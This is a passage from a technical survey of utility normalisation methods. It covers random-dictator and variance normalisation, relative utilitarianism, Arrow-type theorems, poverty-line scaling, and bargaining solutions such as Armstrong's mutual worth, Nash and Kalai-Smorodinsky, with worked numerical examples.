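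In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (September 2019), Stuart Armstrong tried to keep the appeal of mean-max without relying on a random policy. He pointed out that "random" is hard to define. If one option opens up twenty further choices and another opens up none, a random policy could give all twenty-one possibilities equal probability, or give the second option as much probability as the other twenty together. A random policy also includes actions that make no sense under any of the utility functions being considered.

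Armstrong replaced it with a random-dictator policy, which picks one of the utility functions at random and follows the best policy for that function. The divisor for u is then

E[u | best policy for u] − E[u | random-dictator policy].

Duplicates and irrelevant information don't change this divisor, because they don't affect what any best policy achieves. But the divisor does depend on which other functions are in the sum, whereas the earlier measures treat each function separately.

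This dependence favours majorities. Suppose someone has a 90% degree of belief in u and 10% in v, and the random dictator picks each function with those probabilities. Suppose also that each function loses G when the other's best policy replaces its own. The random dictator follows v's policy 10% of the time, so the divisor is 0.1G for u and 0.9G for v. When we also multiply by the degrees of belief, u gets 0.9/(0.1G) = 9/G and v gets 0.1/(0.9G), or about 0.11/G. The odds in favour of u rise from 9:1 to 81:1. Armstrong noticed this double counting, and saw that nine similar functions would gain in the same way against a tenth. He suggested using the square roots of the degrees of belief, but thought that every obvious repair would make the result jump in some cases.

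One reader worried that a random dictator would never choose everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random dictator only sets the scale. Suppose there are n functions, each with its own favourite option worth 1, a shared second choice worth 1/2, and everything else worth 0. All the functions get the same divisor, so dividing doesn't change which option has the highest total. Before division, each favourite totals 1 and the shared second choice totals n/2, so the second choice wins whenever n is greater than 2.

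Terrible options that nobody would choose can't affect the random-dictator scale, though they can affect the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with Abdullah, who awards charitable grants. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans. He has three serious applications, and a fourth that proposes to look for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. If he finds the two theories equally likely and uses range normalisation, the totals are as follows:

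| Application | All sentient creatures | Only humans | Total without the rat research | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Abdullah should fund the disease programme if the rat research is not among the applications. Adding the rat research increases the range of the all-species theory from 10 to 70, so normalising shrinks that theory's differences between the serious applications, and cash transfers become the best choice. Variance normalisation reverses the decision in the same way. Yet the rat research is worse than the disease programme on both theories, so adding it seems a poor reason for Abdullah to change his mind.

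Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only along the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options we can't improve on by one theory's standards without doing worse by another's. The rat research is not on the frontier, so it no longer affects the scale.

Neither the Pareto frontier nor the random dictator can help the conservationist, however. Both u and v rise with every hectare planted, so planting as much as possible is best under either function. That makes it the only option on the frontier and the one the random dictator would choose, so both methods give a divisor of zero. This doesn't matter if the conservationist is choosing among the reference person's own options, since the same option is best under both functions. But the conservationist may face gambles that the two functions rank differently, and then needs a relative weight that neither method can supply.

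### The principle of equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord make the main case for variance. They start from the principle of equal say, which says that theories a person is equally confident in should, in some sense, have equal influence over that person's decisions.

They argue that range normalisation violates this principle when theories distribute their values differently. A Bipolar theory puts almost all options at one of two levels, such as permissible and forbidden. On an Outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose that, of a thousand equally likely options, a Bipolar theory puts 500 at 0 and 500 at 1, while an Outlier theory puts one at 0, one at 1 and the rest at 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but two random options differ by 1 about half the time on the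 Bipolar theory and are usually equal on the Outlier theory. The theories' standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.022, so variance normalisation gives the Outlier theory about 22 times as much weight relative to the Bipolar theory as range normalisation does.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe Sophie, who has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Saving a family of four is worth roughly 4 out of 20 billion, or 0.0000000002 of the utilitarian range. The difference between lying and not lying is the entire absolutist range. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore refuse to lie, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

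The one machine owner in 500,000 has a similar effect on the conservationist's linear value, because range normalisation scales u down to cover a possibility that hardly ever arises.

Examples like these count against the range, but they don't show that variance is better than other measures. The paper gives two formal arguments for variance. One treats a theory's scores for the options as the coordinates of a point, so a theory that scores two options 3 and 4 is the point (3, 4). Theories that give every option the same score lie on the diagonal and have no influence on any choice, so the distance from a theory to the nearest point on the diagonal can measure its influence. If we measure this distance in a straight line, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories with equal influence have equal variance.

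The conclusion depends on this choice of distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, equal influence means equal average distance from the median, which gives u a relative weight of 0.055 in the village. If we take only the largest difference along any coordinate, we get range normalisation. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument alone is not enough.

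Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how a person's confidence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount of confidence in one theory, T. This can reverse the ranking of options A and B only if they were almost tied. The chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between A and B on T, because a bigger gap can overturn a bigger lead. Averaging this gap over pairs of options gives the mean difference, so giving each theory the same chance of being decisive leads to mean-difference normalisation.

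But being decisive matters more when more is at stake. The chance of a reversal and T's gain from it are both proportional to the gap, so their product, the expected gain, is proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance, so equalising the expected gain means normalising by variance. The paper describes this as the more natural reading of voting power and tentatively concludes that variance is the best measure, since it is the only one that both arguments support.

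One reply is that we need not give theories equal influence. If very little is at stake in most decisions according to some theory, perhaps our calculations should reflect that. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare, though they think it matters if the aim is to limit the influence of extreme theories or to supply a scale where none exists.

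A more technical reply is that variance depends on how we count options, as the example of the million ways of planting trees showed. The voting argument draws pairs of options at random, so it already needs probabilities for them. The paper takes these probabilities from the decision-maker's most basic beliefs, before any evidence, about which options might come up. This gives a definite answer for each person, but two people who differ only in those beliefs could get different weights for the same theories.

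A reference population makes the counting easier, because there is a natural way to count people. We can also estimate a variance from a sample, a practical advantage that a reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out. A random sample of 1,000 people from the population of 500,000 would miss its only machine owner 99.8% of the time. The estimated weight would then be 0.5 under either measure, compared with full-population weights of 0.49 under variance and 0.011 under range.

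If we count people, we must still choose how to spread probability over what each of them could do. In the village of ten, the coin toss between nothing and the maximum gave a weight of 0.015 under variance. The weight is also 0.015 if each villager is equally likely to plant any amount up to their limit, but it falls to 0.008 if each plants the maximum with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing.

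## One set of alternatives for everyone

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's range-normalised utilities, uses no reference person. It measures every range over the same set of social alternatives, each of which describes how things turn out for everybody. The alternatives might be all the budgets a town could adopt. Ann's range would run from the budget she likes least to the one she likes most, and so would Bob's, although neither of them could enact a budget alone. If Ann becomes rich, her range stays the same unless her money changes which budgets the town could adopt.

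Several theorems derive this rule from conditions on social choice that look reasonable. But they take the set of alternatives as given, and choosing that set raises many of the same problems as choosing a person.

### Arrow's theorem and strength of preference

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for turning individual preferences into a social ranking can meet a few modest conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of alternatives and contain no cycles. If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the ranking must place it higher, and no single person may dictate the result. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's choice from a set of options depend only on people's preferences among those options.

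Relative utilitarianism violates the last condition, independence. When the town chooses between a park and a library, Ann's score for the park depends on her best and worst alternatives, which may be neither of these. But independence also rules out any information about how much she cares. Her preferences between only the park and the library tell us that she prefers the park, but not by how much. Gambles between the two don't help, because she will always prefer the one with the higher chance of the park, whether she cares a lot or a little.

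In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions for preferences over gambles and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker versions. They describe the main change as dropping the part of Arrow's independence condition that makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use closely related conditions and explain what each contributes. They replace full independence with a condition that lets society ignore only redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if everyone finds it just as good as some gamble over the others, though the gamble may differ from person to person. A redundant alternative is never anyone's only best or only worst option, so it doesn't affect the utility ranges. A second condition, anonymity, requires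 the social ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences.

Dhillon and Mertens add a very weak form of monotonicity (more support for an option should not count against it) and a form of continuity (tiny changes in people's preferences should not make society's preferences jump). Without continuity, their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many others share that person's preferences.

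The continuity condition has to be intricate because the social ranking under relative utilitarianism can change abruptly. Suppose Ann scores three options at 1, 0.52 and 0, while Bob scores them at 0, 0.49 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.01 and 1, so the middle option is best. If Ann's middle score falls towards 0.5 twice as fast as Bob's rises towards it, the middle option remains strictly best until both scores reach 0.5, when society becomes indifferent between all three.

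### How the weights become equal

Börgers and Choo start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and ask what a planner's choices reveal about the weights. Suppose the planner is indifferent about a change that matters only to Ann and Bob. Ann gains as much as she would if 10 percentage points of probability moved from her worst alternative to her best. Bob loses as much as he would if 20 percentage points moved from his best to his worst. The planner must give Ann's normalised utility twice the weight of Bob's, since 2 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.2.

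Harsanyi's conditions allow these weights to vary with people's preferences. A planner could give extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, to protect minorities, or could give hardly any weight to someone whose preferences seem to show bad taste. Three axioms remove this freedom:

- Separability says that the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's may depend on their preferences but not on anyone else's. With at least three people, it follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. This rules out extra weight for being unusual.
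- Invariance says that the ratio must not change when people change their minds only about redundant alternatives. If the theorem covers a rich enough variety of preferences, each person's weight must then be the same whatever they prefer, which rules out a penalty for bad taste.
- Anonymity makes everyone's weight equal.

The proof requires more than six alternatives per person and excludes cases in which two people have identical preferences. Börgers and Choo think it reasonable to assume many alternatives, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens. They present their axioms as a description of how a planner behaves and don't argue that a planner ought to follow them.

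Amrita Dhillon had published a similar theorem of her own in 1998. Instead of separability, she used a stronger condition, under which society could first combine the preferences of a small group and then treat the group as one individual. Börgers and Choo found errors in the statement and proof of her main result and published a counterexample to one of the steps. Karni and Weymark consider it an open question whether her axioms lead to relative utilitarianism. The errors don't affect the 1999 theorem, which replaced the condition about groups with monotonicity and continuity.

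Karni and Weymark reach equal weights without asking what society would prefer if people's preferences were different. They add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose that only Ann and Bob care which of two gambles society chooses. Ann prefers the first by 0.2 on her normalised scale, and Bob prefers the second by 0.2 on his. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent, so

(Ann's weight × 0.2) − (Bob's weight × 0.2) = 0,

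and the two weights must be equal. The same argument works for every pair of people, provided that each person cares about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent.

This proof is short because the axiom already measures strength of preference on the 0–1 scale. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 to count just-noticeable increments of pleasure instead. If there are 100 increments between Ann's worst and best alternatives and 50 between Bob's, Ann's 0.2 equals 20 increments and Bob's 0.2 equals 10. Someone who counted increments could accept that equal claims deserve equal treatment and still side with Ann. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their defences of the 0–1 measure are contentious. They also concede that adding an alternative can reverse society's ranking of two others, much as the rat research changed Abdullah's choice.

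### Feasible and possible alternatives

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the choice of set is connected to a condition they call menu independence, which Arrow assumed without listing. The menu is the set of alternatives that society could carry out now, and menu independence requires that removing some of them not change how society ranks the rest. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns people's preferences about things that are not on the menu. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions if it also treats people anonymously, respects the Pareto condition and ranks gambles by expected utility.

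One of the two conditions therefore has to be given up, and they argue that neither is as compelling as it looks. Their objection to menu independence is that the other options available can reasonably affect a choice. They cite Amartya Sen's example of someone who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two.

Peitler and Schlag argue against independence of irrelevant alternatives with an example about five kindergarten children, taken from the economist David Pearce. Under the first option, four of the children get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies slowly of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. The four prefer the first option. To see that they have little to lose, we need to compare one toy with something else that could happen to them. Peitler and Schlag therefore add four alternatives, one for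 each of these children, in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. These alternatives are possible, although they are not among the options available in this choice.

Suppose that, for each of the four children, the extra toy is worth 0.01 of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes. For the fifth child, suppose the illness is the worst possible outcome and no outcome is better than the cure. The choice then depends on which set of alternatives we use to normalise.

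| Alternatives used to normalise | Total for the extra toys | Total for the cure |
|---|---|---|
| The two on the menu | (4 × 1) + 0 = 4 | (4 × 0) + 1 = 1 |
| All six possible alternatives | (4 × 1) + 0 = 4 | (4 × 0.99) + 1 = 4.96 |

If we scale each child's utilities using only the options on the menu, a toy counts as 1 for each of the four children and the cure counts as 1 for the fifth, so the toys win by 4 to 1. If we use all possible alternatives, each of the four loses only 0.01 by giving up a toy, or 0.04 in total, while the fifth gains 1 from the cure. Even 0.01 is too high a value for a toy, because it implies that a child would accept a 1% risk of death to get one more.

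Peitler and Schlag show that each rule follows from weakening one of the two conditions. They call an alternative comparable to a set if everyone finds it exactly as good as some gamble over that set. If we keep independence but let society disregard a menu item only when it is comparable to the rest of the menu, we must normalise over the menu. If we keep menu independence but let society disregard preferences about an alternative outside the menu only when it is comparable to the remaining alternatives, we must normalise over everything possible. Dhillon and Mertens's theorem leads to this second rule because it implicitly assumes menu independence. Both of Peitler and Schlag's theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people. Five children would need 14, so the theorems would apply to them only if there were at least eight more alternatives.

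The main idea of the proof shows why best and worst outcomes determine the scale. Take any menu for Ann, Bob and Cal, and add three alternatives. Each is as good as the best item on the menu for a different person and as bad as the worst for the other two. These alternatives differ only in who gets their best outcome, so an anonymous social ranking must place them level. On the 0–1 scale, the one that favours Ann has a social value equal to her weight, and likewise for Bob and Cal, so their weights must be equal. The added alternatives don't change anyone's best or worst, so we can remove them without affecting the weights. Anonymity has this effect because the social ranking depends only on preferences, which don't show whether Ann's best outcome might matter more to her than Bob's does to him.

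### What a society can do

If we normalise over the menu, a change in what society can do also changes whose preferences count for more. Suppose Ann and Cal each value the park at 3 and the library at 0, while Bob values the park at 0 and the library at 2. With only these two options on the menu, the park wins by 2 to 1.

The town then acquires a site beside Ann's and Cal's houses where it could build a waste incinerator. Ann and Cal would each value the incinerator at −9, and Bob, who lives on the other side of town, would value it at 0. Nobody wants it, but it widens Ann's and Cal's ranges from 3 to 12. The library now scores 9/12 = 0.75 for each of them, and it wins with 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5, compared with 2 for the park. The town's new power to harm Ann and Cal has cut the weight of their preference for the park to a quarter.

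Normalising over everything possible avoids this change, provided the incinerator counted as possible from the start. The library would then have won even before the town acquired the site. Peitler and Schlag would normalise over the menu when outside options matter, as in bargaining, and over everything possible when a comparison needs to be put into context.

We could also normalise only over the Pareto frontier, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggested for moral theories. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a measure of inefficiency that does this. The incinerator is worse than the park for Ann and Cal and no better for Bob, so it would not affect the scale, and the park would win. But the town's abilities would still affect the scale if they extended the frontier. If the town became able to build a stadium worth 12 to Ann and Cal, their ranges would widen to 12, and their preference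 for the park over the library would again lose three quarters of its weight.

### Who draws up the list

"Everything possible" is a much vaguer set than the menu, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. The economist Yves Sprumont made this choice explicit in a 2019 theorem. The planner normalises everyone's utility over the alternatives the planner considers relevant, and the axioms don't determine which ones those are. Peitler and Schlag object that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking a suitable set.

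They say that their axioms determine the relevant set. This is convincing for the menu, since what society can do now is a matter of fact, but less so for the set of everything possible, which their second theorem takes as given. In the kindergarten, a planner who wanted the toys to win could exclude the four alternatives in which another child dies. This would leave only the two original options, and the second rule would give the same 4 to 1 result as the first.

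In one of Peitler and Schlag's applications, society's abilities also affect what counts as possible. A company with a monopoly sells a product to two equally large groups, and a planner must decide whether it may charge them different prices. At a price of p dollars, the first group buys 2,000 − 50p units and the second buys 7,000 − 100p. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's benefit by its consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Because the planner can influence only prices, Peitler and Schlag count as possible every outcome that could result from prices at or above the cost of production. Each group's best possible outcome is therefore to buy at cost.

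If the product costs nothing to make, the company would charge the first group $20 and the second $35, and each group would get 25% of its maximum surplus. If it had to charge everyone the same price, it would choose $30, and the first group would get about 6% of its maximum surplus and the second about 33%. The normalised totals are 0.5 for separate prices and 0.39 for a single price, so the planner should allow separate prices.

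These weights depend on the product's production cost. If it costs nothing to make, the groups' highest possible surpluses are $40,000 and $245,000, so a dollar of surplus counts about six times as much for the first group as for the second. If it cost $30 to make, the highest surpluses would be $2,500 and $80,000, and a dollar would count 32 times as much. A cheaper manufacturing process would therefore change the groups' relative weights even under the rule that normalises over everything possible.

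A complete list of possible alternatives would also include atrocities. The town could enslave or torture any of its residents, and for most people these outcomes would take up nearly the whole range. The choice between a park and a library would then depend largely on how each resident feels about the atrocities. If Bob came to dread his worst outcome twice as much relative to how much he cares about libraries, his preference for the library would have about half the weight. We could exclude such alternatives as unjust, but we would then need a view about which alternatives are just before we could compare people's preferences, and people who disagreed about justice might give the same preferences different weights.

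### Equal slopes at a poverty line

The best possible outcome is especially hard to define for income, which has no obvious upper limit. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) make this objection in *Fair Utilitarianism* and also object to how range normalisation treats people with different attitudes to risk.

Suppose Ann's utility equals her income in thousands of pounds, so she is indifferent to risk. Bob's utility is the square root of his income in thousands, so he dislikes risk. Both earn £64,000, and society has another £1,000 to give to one of them. Under range normalisation, who should get it depends on the highest possible income, even though neither of them will ever have that income. If it is £100,000, Ann's utility is divided by 100 and Bob's by 10. The extra money is then worth 0.010 to Ann and 0.006 to Bob, so Ann should get it. If the highest possible income is £400,000, the divisors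 are 400 and 20. The money is then worth 0.0025 to Ann and 0.0031 to Bob, so Bob should get it.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed setting everyone's utility at 0 for the worst outcome and at 1 for an income at the poverty line. This removes the need for a best outcome, but Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that it can disadvantage poor people who dislike risk. If the poverty line is £16,000, we divide Ann's utility by 16 and Bob's by 4. When Bob earns £15,000 and Ann earns £17,000, another pound then adds about twice as much to Ann's utility as to Bob's. The sum of their utilities would increase if we took money from Bob, who is below the poverty line, and gave it to Ann, who is above it.

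Fleurbaey and Zuber propose making everyone's marginal utility equal at the poverty line. Marginal utility is the slope of the utility function, or roughly the value of one more pound. We divide each person's function by its slope at the line, so every function has a slope of 1 there. In the example, Ann's function stays the same and Bob's is multiplied by 8. The result is what range normalisation would give in the limit as the good and bad reference outcomes approached each other around the poverty line.

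For anyone who doesn't seek risk, the slope of the utility function never increases as income rises. After rescaling, it is therefore at least 1 below the poverty line and at most 1 above it. Moving a pound from someone above the line to someone below it then can't lower the sum of utilities, as long as neither of them crosses the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that no other normalisation guarantees this while respecting people's own preferences over gambles. Requiring every transfer from a richer to a poorer person to be an improvement would conflict with the Pareto condition when people have different attitudes to risk.

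They also give a second argument, which allows for people who like risk. They assume there is a level of consumption at which adding a person is neither good nor bad if everyone else is at that level too. They also assume that, of two populations facing the same risk, the one whose members dislike risk less is at least as well off. These assumptions again lead to equal marginal utilities, now at that level.

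The two kinds of normalisation can lead to very different ways of sharing income. With equal slopes at the poverty line, nobody should be above the line if there is too little income to bring everyone up to it, and nobody should be below it if there is enough. With 0–1 normalisation, the best distribution for some combinations of preferences gives almost everything to one person.

This proposal requires choosing a poverty line instead of a set, and that choice also affects the result. When both earn £64,000, Ann should get the extra £1,000 if the line is £16,000, but Bob should get it if the line is £100,000. But people who disagree about the line disagree about how poor someone must be to have priority, and they can discuss that without deciding what anyone could achieve.

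The method's main limitation is that it applies only to a single good that each person consumes. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that "income" could stand for a broader measure of well-being, as long as the measure respects people's preferences among goods and it seems desirable to transfer it from the better off to the worse off. But Ann's wish for a distant glacier to survive does not depend on how much she consumes. Her utility function for the glacier has zero slope at the poverty line, so we can't divide the function by that slope.

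## When the people being weighed differ in power

Someone who controls a lot can get more or less weight in a sum of utilities than someone who controls little, depending on whose decisions the range covers. If we measure the range of Bob's utility function by what he can do with his own decisions, more power gives him a wider range and so a smaller weight. If we measure it by what he would gain from also controlling other people's decisions, more power leaves him with less to gain, so his range shrinks and his weight grows.

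### The slug and the republic

Stuart Armstrong raised the problem of power in *Gains from trade* (2013), a post about how two parties should share the benefits of cooperating. His example pairs the New Republic, which spans a galaxy and commands its fleets, factories and people, with a slug that may own one leaf. If we range-normalise their utility functions over the same outcomes, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug.

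Armstrong thought the republic would never accept this. He also pointed out that the republic's utility function already merges the preferences of countless individuals, so it makes little sense to give it the same weight as one slug's.

Armstrong's alternative scales each party's utility function by how much that party would value complete control of the other's decisions. He argues that two agents who expect to keep meeting should put their utility functions on a common scale, add them, and both maximise the sum. Each party's preferences then influence the other's decisions, and he bases the scale on this influence because he takes it to be what they are trading.

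The method needs a default point, which is the outcome that follows if the parties reach no agreement. In a simple trade, both go home with what they brought. Let d be someone's utility at the default point, and U their utility if they controlled both parties' decisions. Their score for an outcome x is

(u(x) − d) / (U − d),

so the default scores 0 and full control scores 1. The parties choose the outcome with the highest total score. Armstrong called this the mutual worth bargaining solution.

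Controlling the slug would bring the republic at most one more leaf. The republic's U − d is therefore tiny, and dividing by it multiplies the republic's utility function by a huge number. The slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so its function shrinks almost to nothing, and the republic's preferences determine nearly everything.

A later post, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), explains how mutual worth differs from range normalisation. Both methods divide by the most utility someone would give up to take over all the decisions. Under range normalisation, they take over from a nemesis who is trying to minimise their utility, while under mutual worth, they take over from the default, where they already control whatever is theirs. A galactic republic would give up a great deal of utility to escape a nemesis, but very little to improve on its default.

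### Dividing eleven units

Suppose Ann holds 1 unit of some resource and Bob holds 10. Both have diminishing returns. If Ann ends up with a units and Bob with b, their utilities are

u_A = ½√a and u_B = √b.

They pool their 11 units and choose the division that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. Let w be the weight of u_A relative to u_B. The sum is highest when moving a little more of the resource in either direction would no longer increase it, which happens when

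a/b = (w/2)².

Four ways of setting the scale give very different divisions:

| Scale | Divisor for u_A | Divisor for u_B | Relative weight of u_A | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Range from 0 to 11 units for both | 1.66 | 3.32 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Range from 0 to own holding | 0.5 | 3.16 | 6.3 | 10 | 1 |
| Mutual worth | 1.16 | 0.154 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 10.95 |

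Without any scaling, Ann gets a quarter as much as Bob because of the arbitrary ½ in her utility function, not because of Bob's larger holding.

If both ranges run from 0 to 11 units, dividing by the ranges removes the ½. Ann's and Bob's normalised functions are then the same, so the sum is highest when they get equal shares. Bob gives up 4.5 of his 10 units because the scale doesn't depend on how much each person brought, which is also why the slug does well against the republic.

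Under own reference, each range covers what a person could do alone, from wasting their whole holding to making full use of it. Ann's range is 0.5 and Bob's is 3.16, so her function gets 6.3 times the weight of his. An extra unit is a large improvement relative to what Ann can do alone, but a small one relative to what Bob can. With these square-root functions, they exchange holdings: Ann gets 10 units and Bob gets 1. If Bob had started with 100 units, Ann would have ended with 100.

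Mutual worth reverses this. Control of all 11 units would raise Ann's utility from 0.5 to 1.66, a gain of 1.16. Bob's would rise only from 3.16 to 3.32, a gain of 0.154. Dividing each utility function by its gain gives Ann's about an eighth of the weight of Bob's, and she keeps only a twentieth of a unit.

Ann is worse off than if she had never met Bob. Her utility falls from 0.5 to 0.11, giving her a score of −0.34. Bob scores 0.95, so the total is about 0.62, compared with 0 for the default. The other three methods leave Bob worse off than the default. Since there are only 11 units, Ann and Bob can each gain only if the other loses.

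### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Many theories of bargaining rule out such losses from the start. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines how agents in distant parts of the universe could settle on a compromise without communicating. Treutlein requires that no agent do worse than at the default point, because a rational agent who expected to lose would not take part.

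The two best-known bargaining solutions both meet this requirement. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the default, it selects the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

The default sets the zero, and no unit is needed. If we double u_B, every product doubles, so the same outcome is still best.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, uses the same scale as mutual worth, with the default at 0 and a person's best possible outcome at 1. But instead of maximising the total, the parties choose the best outcome at which everyone has the same score.

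With 11 units, both solutions leave Ann with 1 unit and Bob with 10, since any other division would harm one of them. To see how the solutions differ, suppose Ann and Bob can produce 9 more units by working together, for a total of 20, but still have 1 and 10 if they don't.

| Solution | Ann's share | Bob's share | Relative weight of u_A that gives this division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.0 | 15.0 | 1.15 |
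| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.2 | 13.8 | 1.33 |
| Mutual worth | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.75 |

All three solutions now leave both of them better off. At the Nash division, giving Ann slightly more would raise her gain by the same percentage as it lowered Bob's. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets about 43% of the gain they would have from taking everything, which takes 5.2 extra units for Ann and 3.8 for Bob. Mutual worth maximises the total of the two scores, however unequal they are, so it gives Ann 17% of her largest possible gain and Bob 78% of his.

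The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not add utilities, but their divisions imply weights, which the last column shows. Treutlein points out that every outcome on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum, so he rejects Armstrong's idea that maximising a sum is itself an advantage of mutual worth. One can choose a fair outcome first and then calculate the weights, instead of choosing weights and accepting the outcome they produce.

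The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select an outcome on the Pareto frontier, treat the parties anonymously and give the same result however we scale the utility functions. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the Nash solution, provided the default stays the same. It can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, if new options raise the highest utility one person could get without raising anyone else's, that person can't end up worse off.

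Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of a case with three players. Two players share a utility function, and the three must divide one unit of surplus between that shared goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, as if the shared goal had only one supporter. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds, because its gain appears twice in the product. Mutual worth would give it the entire surplus, since any surplus given to it raises two players' scores.

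### How power affects the default

Armstrong objected that the Nash solution has no concept of relative power. The formula has no separate term for power, but power affects the default. If Ann and Bob each held 5.5 units, the Nash solution would divide the 20 units equally. If Bob could seize Ann's unit whenever they failed to agree, the default would be 0 and 11, and Ann's share of the 20 would fall from 5.0 to 3.2.

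The default can also be a contest. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide what happens to wild ecosystems. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If they are equally likely to win, the default is worth 50 to each.

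The ecologists and welfarists can both do better by compromising, because they care most about different things. The ecologists might give up many insects if they could keep large animals and a variety of species. Tomasik uses a simple curve to describe the available compromises. If the two sides are equally matched, the Nash solution on that curve gives the ecologists 63 and the welfarists 61. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, it gives them 89 and the welfarists 33. Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", although whether they should be is a separate question.

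Another way to include power is to raise each person's gain to some exponent before multiplying. If Ann's exponent were 1/11 and Bob's 10/11, in line with their holdings, Ann would get only 1.8 of the 20 units. But their holdings have already set the default, so this would count the same advantage twice. The exponents make more sense if they stand for something else, such as patience. In models where people take turns making offers, the less patient person has a weaker bargaining position.

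All of these solutions depend on identifying the default, which can be hard. *Gains from trade* assumes there is one, and suggests that a threat makes someone's default worse while an offer improves on it. Treutlein considers two candidates. One is what happens if everyone just pursues their own goals. The other is a "threat point", at which each party does whatever would most improve its bargaining position. He shows that bargaining from a threat point can leave someone worse off than if everyone had ignored one another.

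### Small differences and small wants

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai pointed out that mutual worth gives strange results when utility is linear. Suppose Ann holds 5.4 of the 11 units and Bob holds 5.6. Ann would gain 5.6 from full control and Bob would gain 5.4, so each unit scores 1/5.6 = 0.179 for her and 1/5.4 = 0.185 for him, and the total is highest when Bob gets everything. If their holdings were swapped, Ann would get everything.

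Another reader noticed that this can make people turn down offers that would benefit everyone. Suppose that before they trade, Bob can accept an offer that brings him 1 more unit and Ann 1.4 more. If he accepts, he will have 6.6 units and she will have 6.8, and she will then get all 13.4 when they trade. So Bob should refuse, unless they have agreed to fix the default before any such offer arrives.

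Armstrong replied that any method that maximises a sum will jump to one extreme when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line. He thought this would rarely matter, since most people have diminishing returns for most things. He also saw no reason to prefer a division near the middle. Utility functions already include people's attitudes to risk, so a chance of winning or losing a lot is no worse than its expected utility.

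Diminishing returns can also cause trouble. In another of Dai's examples, Alice and Bob hold 1 unit each. Alice's utility is linear. Bob's is the same up to 1 unit, but each further unit is worth only a ninth as much to him, and beyond 1.9 units he wants no more. Full control would gain Bob only 0.1, so mutual worth multiplies his function by 10. Each unit between 1 and 1.9 then counts 10/9 for him and 1 for Alice. He therefore gets 1.9 units and she keeps 0.1, even though he barely wants the extra resources.

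The same effect can make a poor person powerful. Suppose Ann has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100, and they consider only three outcomes: Ann takes everything, Bob takes everything, or both keep what they have. On the mutual worth scale, taking everything scores 1 for either person, while losing everything scores −1 for Ann and −0.5 for Bob. The total is 0.5 if Ann takes everything and 0 in the other two cases, so Ann gets Bob's money even though she is poorer. Armstrong used this example to answer a reader who thought that mutual worth favours the stronger party. It shows that the result depends on each person's possible loss relative to their possible gain, as well as on their holdings.

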